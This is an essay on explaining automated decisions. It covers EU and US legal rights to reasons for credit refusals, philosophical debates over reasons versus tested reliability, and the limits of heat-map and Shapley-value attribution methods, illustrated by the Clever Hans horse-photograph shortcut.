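Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

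The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must make the explanation concise and intelligible, however complex its system is. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

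A printout of a network's weights therefore fails as an explanation in law for much the same reason as in the philosophy of science. The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be faithful, so a merely plausible story about the decision would not be enough. An explanation that cited race when the tool had used age and criminal record would probably fail too, even if it predicted the scores well. In this respect the Court requires more than Zerilli does.

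By law, an explanation should mainly be in words. The GDPR calls for "clear and plain language", with visualisation in addition where appropriate. Under guidelines that the Court cites, the information should come with real, tangible examples. Pictures and examples can therefore support a statement, but a company that sent only pictures would risk non-compliance.

CK also needed a way to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted her to have the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy, or the privacy of other people, must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore receive a short statement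 while a judge checks it against the details. This arrangement is sensible because the person who has to act on an explanation is rarely the one best able to test it.

A second right comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 86*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides this right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the final decision after seeing a score.

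Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that an amending law of July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date but postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change the wording of Article 86, but it also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already applies because the Act lists the system she is complaining about, and no court seems to have settled the point. Systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank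 that keeps its current scoring model could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

Since long before deep learning, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars a lender from telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. For example, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason, even if she cannot tell from this whether she has lived at her address for too short a time.

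This is a duty to put reasons into words, but it requires little detail. The applicant can check the recorded length of her residence, but she may not learn how much longer she would have to stay to get the loan. A counterfactual of the kind the European court suggested would tell her that.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. Under the circular, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender cannot excuse itself on the ground that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation of the law but did not change the Act or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. Lenders that use such models must still give specific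 reasons, but they now have less official guidance on which reasons are sufficient.

### Do people meet the standard themselves?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told Wired in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He said that people can't explain most of what they do, and that someone who has to explain why they hired a candidate will make up a story. He proposed that regulators instead judge networks by their performance, for example by testing them for bias.

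John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and two colleagues developed this into an argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). They suspect that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so demand too much of algorithms. They would hold both to the same standard by asking for explanations at the level of practical reasons. In his later paper, Zerilli adds that this equal treatment is only a starting point, and that features of a particular system can override it.

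The psychological evidence supports Hinton's premise that people often confabulate, but asking them for reasons can still serve a purpose. A judge may be mistaken about what moved her to convict, but she is still committed to the reasons she gives in writing. An appeal court can overturn the verdict if those reasons do not support it, and lawyers can cite them in later, similar cases. In this sense, giving reasons is a way of taking responsibility, as Brandom holds.

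A bank that uses a network can take responsibility in the same way, by stating a policy and accepting that others will hold it to that policy. But unlike a judge, the bank hands the next decision to a network that may not follow the policy. If the bank says it lends on income and debt while its network also relies on addresses, it has committed itself to a policy it isn't following. So the bank can sincerely offer its policy as the reason only if someone has checked that the network follows it. The check has to show that the policy is faithful to how the network decides, but it doesn't require a full account of the mechanism.

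In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply to Zerilli and his colleagues that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations, such as automated transport. Some differences between networks and people support this view. A prejudiced loan officer harms only her own customers, while one flawed model can refuse people in every branch of a bank. People know roughly what mistakes other people make, but this helps little in predicting when an image classifier will mistake an elephant for a car. Engineers who find a fault in a network can also often correct it, but no one can retrain a judge's brain in the same way.

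The expense and effort of checking also matter. Zerilli's council can refuse to have its members' brains scanned partly because the scans would be expensive and residents would learn little from them. A bank can rerun its loan model with a different debt figure in seconds. Because this check is quick and informative, it is fair to ask more of the bank, whatever we ask of people. The same reasoning supports demanding tests of which inputs changed a decision, but gives much less support to demanding a complete trace of the network's features for every refused loan.

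### Tested reliability in place of reasons

Hinton proposes judging networks by their performance, and Alex John London defends a more careful version of this idea for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on convincing but mistaken theories. London concludes that the first question about a medical AI system should be whether careful testing shows it to be accurate for a particular use.

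In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma set out what can justify trust in an opaque medical system: tests of its results, how well it works when conditions change, its record of past successes and failures, and what experts know about the field. They add that a trustworthy result does not settle what a doctor should do, which also depends on the patient's values.

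Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that any familiar kind of trust explains why. Test scores are not enough on their own, because training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, and unusual cases may be much more common in the world than a test suggests.

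Trust in instruments doesn't fit deep networks either. Astronomers relied on telescopes before they understood optics, and they were right to, because a stable physical process connects a lens to what it magnifies. No such process connects a network's output to the world, since the output comes from a function the network has learned. Scientists trust computer simulations because they know the principles behind them and when those principles apply. Duede argues that scientists lack this knowledge of deep networks.

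The remaining option is to trust a network as we would an expert. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can check the proof. Duede argues that if a network has reasons for its output, nobody can evaluate them in this way. He thinks relying on networks will require a new kind of justification, based partly on experiments on the networks themselves.

His argument applies to London's example of aspirin, which resembles the telescope because its effect depends on physical processes that vary little from one tablet to the next. Its long record is therefore a better guide to how the next dose will work than a network's test score is to how the network will handle an unfamiliar input. This is a difference of degree, because drugs also fail in patients unlike those in the trials. Durán and Jongsma's longer list of evidence answers part of Duede's objection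 to test scores. The traces of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers show that investigators can now evaluate some of a network's steps, at least for a simple ability.

Zerilli discusses an example of what testing can miss. Hospital records linked asthma with better recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treated asthma patients more aggressively. Asthma itself does not protect against pneumonia. A network trained on such records could predict recovery accurately on every test drawn from them. But if a hospital then used its low-risk scores to send asthma patients home, they would lose the treatment that had made the predictions accurate. Zerilli notes that in cases like this it is not enough to know that the system associates asthma with recovery. The missing fact is about the hospital rather than the network, but a doctor who knew that asthma had lowered the score would at least know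 to investigate that link.

### A reliable system that fails one person

CK's case is a good test of whether reliability can replace reasons. The judgment does not include an accuracy figure for Dun & Bradstreet's system, so suppose it correctly classifies 98% of the applicants who would pay and 98% of those who would not. If 500 of 10,000 applicants would fail to pay, the system refuses 490 of them, along with 190 of the 9,500 who would pay. More than one in four of the 680 people it refuses would therefore have paid.

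The phone operator has a good reason to use this system. CK, who may be one of the 190, can do nothing with the figure of 98%. What would help her depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | What a stated reason would let her do |
|---|---|
| The agency recorded someone else's unpaid bill under her name | Show that the bill is not hers |
| Her address lowered her score | Argue that addresses should not count |
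| Her data and the criteria were sound, but her case is unusual | Offer evidence the system lacked, such as years of paid bills |
| The agency sent her a different score from the one behind the refusal | Ask it to explain the difference |

The last row is close to what the Vienna court suspected, and the Court of Justice of the European Union said that such a difference, if established, would need explaining.

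A defender of reliability could offer CK a human review instead of reasons. A careful reviewer might find the unpaid bill and correct the file. But the reviewer would need to know that the bill had lowered her score, so someone would still need the reason. CK is also much more likely than the reviewer to notice that the bill isn't hers.

Reliability is also hard to establish for refusals. The operator never learns whether the people it turned away would have paid, so it cannot count the 190 unless it gives contracts to some applicants the system would refuse. Doctors can often check a network's reading of a medical scan by taking a tissue sample. Once they have confirmed a diagnosis this way, the patient needs the network's reasons much less than CK needs the agency's.

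## What each view asks of explanation methods

Good results on a standard test can hide a bad reason for a decision. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of thing. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, and nobody noticed for nearly a decade that a classifier was using the tag to identify horses.

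*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was discovered. The classifier turned small patches of a photograph into lists of numbers called Fisher vectors and took a weighted sum of them, so it was not a deep network. The researchers made a heat map, colouring each pixel by how much it contributed to the "horse" score, and the strongest colour lay on the tag. The classifier stopped labelling a horse photograph "horse" when they removed its tag, and it gave that label to a sports car in a meadow when they added the tag.

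They also studied a deep network that scored almost the same on horses (81.6% average precision, against 80.5%). Its heat map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to its output. But the network used strips of plain blue at the border as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually produced these strips around aeroplanes. People looking through the heat maps had missed this. The researchers found it with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps, and changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the output.

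Such shortcuts take their nickname from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

### Dividing a score between inputs

Heat maps are a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. (Here a "feature" is an input, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, not a pattern in the activations.) The method behind the horse heat map, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the model. If two units contributed 4 and 2 to a score of 6, the method assigns them those amounts, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the score.

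SHAP, the technique in the loan example, estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a model, the calculation adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change when that input is added.

Suppose a classifier's "horse" score depends on only two inputs, the animal and the tag, and that the score is 0 with neither, 10 with the animal alone, 20 with the tag alone and 50 with both.

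| Order | Rise from the animal | Rise from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Animal first, then tag | 10 | 40 |
| Tag first, then animal | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

For *n* inputs, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S) ]

S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out input i, and *v*(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so for photographs the software only estimates the values, and it hides pixels in blocks to save time.

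The values 20 and 30 add up to the full score of 50, but they don't show that the animal and the tag together score 20 more than the sum of their separate scores. Shapley's method splits this extra 20 equally between them. A second classifier that added 20 for an animal and 30 for a tag would have the same Shapley values.

The difference matters if someone removes the tag. Suppose both classifiers label any score of 15 or more "horse". Without the tag, the additive classifier still scores 20 and keeps the label, while the other drops to 10 and loses it. Someone who had only the values 20 and 30 could not tell whether the decision depended on the tag. Some versions of the method report the extra 20 separately, as an interaction, but a thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

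Other attribution methods measure slightly different things. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes a little. Integrated gradients averages that rate as the whole input fades in from a baseline, such as a black picture, then multiplies the average by that input's total change. If the first classifier computes 10*a* + 20*t* + 20*at*, where *a* and *t* run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), integrated gradients also gives 20 and 30. With both present, the gradient gives 30 and 40, which are also the amounts the score would lose if someone removed the animal or the tag. They match exactly only because this formula is so simple.

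Anyone calculating Shapley values for a real photograph also has to decide what "without the tag" means. They might paint the tag black, blur it or cover it with grass, and each choice can give a different score.

### Tests that attribution methods failed

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether a model depends on a watermark. Their proof covers any method with two properties. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline:

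Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(x) − average of *f*(X)

Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would have had on its own.

A model with a single input shows where the trouble comes from. Completeness fixes the input's contribution as the output minus the average output. If these are 30 and 10, the contribution is +20, whether a slightly larger input would raise the output, lower it or leave it alone. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same can happen with many inputs, as long as the type of model is flexible enough, which ordinary neural networks are. For any rule that uses the contributions to decide whether a model depends on an input,

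specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule is right about a model that depends on the input, and specificity is the probability that it is right about a model that doesn't. Each is measured on the model of that kind for which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the contributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether small changes to the input would affect the output much. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

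Their alternative is to change the input repeatedly and record what the model does. If a pixel can shift the output by at least ε somewhere within a range δ, and the output never changes faster than *L* times the pixel, the chance that *n* random trials detect the shift is

1 − (1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five trials give a 92% chance. But the number of trials needed grows quickly, and ten pixels together need roughly 20,000. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed only a few edited photographs, because they had already used a heat map to identify the tag as the thing to remove. Using a heat map to choose what to test is reasonable, provided somebody then does the experiment.

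Some heat maps hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout, so their maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative contributions were scrambled by then. Networks trained on shuffled labels also produced maps that an analyst could easily mistake for sensible ones, as did an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

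*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. If a picture contains only a bird, almost any method will highlight the bird. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that one, and its maps differed from those for a network with random weights.

### The watermark case, seven years later

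Heat maps could be tested against this objection on pictures with a second conspicuous object, such as a watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

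The networks trained with the watermark as a useful clue learned to rely on it. Given a random dog picture and a random cat picture, they gave the dog the higher "dog" score 92% of the time, but this fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both kinds of picture. So we would expect their heat maps to highlight the watermark more than those of the other networks.

The importance that the five attribution methods assigned to the watermark barely depended on whether it had been a useful clue in training. With all five, pixels under the watermark typically got about twice the average importance, whichever pictures the network had learned from. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training, rather than equally common on cats and dogs, explained at most 3%. The watermark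 got the most importance in networks that had never seen one in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the picture. They measured whether the maps reveal a learned shortcut, which is slightly different from whether the watermark affected a decision. Their results suggest that it did affect the networks trained without watermarks, whose success rate fell from 90% to 87% when half the pictures had one. Maps that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been partly right about individual decisions. But an engineer who took them as evidence of a learned shortcut would have been wrong about two of the three kinds of network.

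In the original case, the heat map might have highlighted the copyright tag even if the classifier had ignored it, so the evidence that the classifier used the tag comes from the edited photographs. The deep network's heat map for a tagged photograph did not highlight the tag, but Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of their method for the two classifiers. The difference between the heat maps may therefore not be due only to what each classifier had learned.

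*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, which the proof checker Lean has verified. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that applicants' incomes and rents rise and fall together, and that of two equally accurate loan models, one relies mainly on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, so it may change whenever the bank retrains. A ranking that never changes has to leave the two inputs tied, so it is incomplete. This is a problem for a bank that wants to describe its policy by ranking the inputs. It matters less to a refused applicant, who needs to know only about the model that refused her.

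### Do accurate heat maps help people?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on heat maps whose accuracy the researchers could set exactly. They invented an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The lines also had other peaks and valleys as distractions, and a heat map highlighted the stretch that mattered. For three of the four groups of participants, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more.

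People with fully accurate heat maps predicted 69% of the decisions correctly, compared with 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% in the other groups. Guessing would give 50%. Of the 51 people with fully accurate maps, 23 got at least 16 out of 20 right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the other 28 scored near chance, so even fully accurate maps didn't help them.

When asked what the AI had relied on, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, and two said they had found no pattern. This looks like the understanding without explanation that Lipton described. But a few typed words are a crude test of what someone can put into words, and Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned to use the map without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. Stating the rule was a stronger sign of understanding than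 predicting well, since 12 of the 14 people in this group who stated it correctly also predicted well.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. Of those shown accurate maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% of those shown the two least accurate kinds, even though these groups did barely better than guessing. This is a reason to be wary of studies that rely on such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heat maps gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted the classification. Their answers show which maps experienced people like, but not whether the maps are accurate.

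### Other explanations of the same photograph

The edited horse photograph is a counterfactual explanation in the form of a picture. It supports the short, true statement that the classifier would not have labelled the photograph a horse without the tag. An automatic search for the smallest change might instead have made scattered pixel changes that nobody could see.

An interpretability researcher would want to find the part of the model through which the tag has its effect. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide mechanistic methods into those that only observe a model and those that change it. The researcher might observe that some numbers in the model are high whenever a picture has a tag. To show that the classifier uses them, she would need an interchange intervention, which replaces them with their values from an untagged picture. The Fisher vector classifier summarises eight areas of each picture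 separately, so she would start with the numbers for the lower areas.

Prototypes could easily mislead people here. If the ten pictures with the highest "horse" scores all showed horses, most viewers would notice the horses and not the small text. A better set would include the sports car. SpRAy would also help, because it sorted the horse pictures into four groups by what the classifier relied on: the horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, a tag in an upright picture, or a tag in a wide one.

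For a deep network with the same shortcut, a natural language autoencoder might produce a description that accurately mentions small text in the lower left corner. But the description would probably mention the grass and the fence too, and would not show which of these had determined the label. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a language model that accepts pictures could explain its own decision in words, but it might well cite the mane and the long legs, as a person would, even if it had relied on the text in the corner.

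### What each view would accept

The table applies the main views to the horse photograph. The test in the entry on trained users extends Collins's work on scientists to people who work with networks. Collins did not propose this test himself.

| View | What counts as an explanation | Test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations are statements | The sentence about the missing tag, or a true self-report; a heat map only once someone states what it shows | Is the statement true, and does it answer the question? | The label stays "horse" after someone removes the tag |
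| Explanations describe mechanisms | An account of the internal numbers that carry the tag's effect, in words or a diagram | Does changing those numbers change the output as the account predicts? | The output stays the same or changes in some other way |
| Networks follow tacit rules | A rule that an investigator states, together with the internal state behind it | Does changing that one state affect every picture the rule covers? | The change affects only one picture |
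| Examples and practice can give understanding | Strictly nothing here, for Lipton, but prototypes and edited pictures can do the same job | Do learners predict decisions on new pictures better than people who studied unrelated ones? | They do no better |
| Explanations need trained readers | Any of these, if people who know the field can work with it | Do competent users accept it, and can they use it to find faults? | They cannot use it, or they accept it just as readily for an untrained network |
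| Reliability can replace explanation | Nothing, because none is needed | Is the classifier accurate on pictures from new sources? | It misses horses in pictures without tags |

A single heat map can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it highlights the tag for a network that ignores tags, it fails the test for mechanisms, but experienced users may still accept it. Acceptance is the weakest test on its own, because even maps from randomised networks can look plausible. Collins could reply that competent users are the people who would learn to distrust such maps, and many of them have done so since 2018.

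Intervention is the most widely useful test. People who want true statements need it to check claims about causes, and a teacher needs it to know which of a learner's predictions are right. Even someone who cares only about reliability would want to know how the classifier performs on pictures without tags.

### Where each view would put research effort

Those who want explanations in words have most to gain from better translation, such as training that rewards a description only if its readers can predict what happens when someone edits the picture. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) doubts that translation will always be possible, arguing that deep learning produces abstractions that humans currently have no adequate way to represent. Fazi's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. The watermark cases do not support this doubt, because a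 copyright tag is easy to describe, but they show that such a pattern can still go unnoticed for years.

Mechanists would put better causal tests first. Networks with planted shortcuts help because researchers know the right answer in advance. But a method can find a bright watermark just by highlighting whatever stands out, so Clark and colleagues recommend planting clues that blend into the background. Someone looking for tacit rules would also check how far the cause extends, for instance whether one internal state handles the tag on both horses and cars, and in every corner of the picture.

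Those who think examples can explain a network's decisions have better teaching as their priority. In the user studies for *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a picture with one part highlighted and chose which of five concepts it matched. Ten typical pictures illustrated each concept, and participants also tried to name the concepts they recognised in a word or two. *FaCT* (2025) describes a survey with 38 complete responses that compared sets of ten pictures with and without highlighting, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept. Someone who recognises a concept, such as a copyright tag, may still not know that the classifier relies on it. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that how people learn to read an explanation deserves as much attention as its accuracy. A sociologist of expertise would agree, and would want to study engineers who have used these tools for months rather than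 volunteers new to them.

The remaining priority is better validation without explanation. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model with what it represents. Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which pieces move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Everyone can see how the model works, but it took separate evidence to show that such preferences cause segregation in real cities. Similarly, knowing exactly how the horse classifier works would not make copyright tags a good sign of horses.

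Tests on new data can reveal such a weak link without any explanation. A user who saw the drop from 92% to 79% in Clark and colleagues' networks would have known that something was wrong, but not what. The researchers could produce that drop only because they knew which clue to rebalance. Pictures from a new source might have had the same watermarks. Such tests therefore work best when somebody already has an idea of what the model might be relying on, and explanations are one source of such ideas.

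Supporters of all these views would have reason to run one experiment together. Researchers would train pairs of networks that differ only in whether a planted clue was correlated with the label during training, and would vary how noticeable the clue is from pair to pair. They would give different groups of participants heat maps, prototypes, written descriptions, or only the networks' scores on new data. Participants would predict how each network labels pictures with the clue added or removed, say what they think the network relies on, and decide whether they would use it on pictures from an unfamiliar source.

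The networks' actual outputs would show which predictions and statements were right. If written descriptions worked best even for clues that hardly stand out, translation would deserve more of the effort. If prototypes worked best, teaching would deserve more. If people given only test scores chose equally well which networks to use, explanations would be hard to justify for that purpose.
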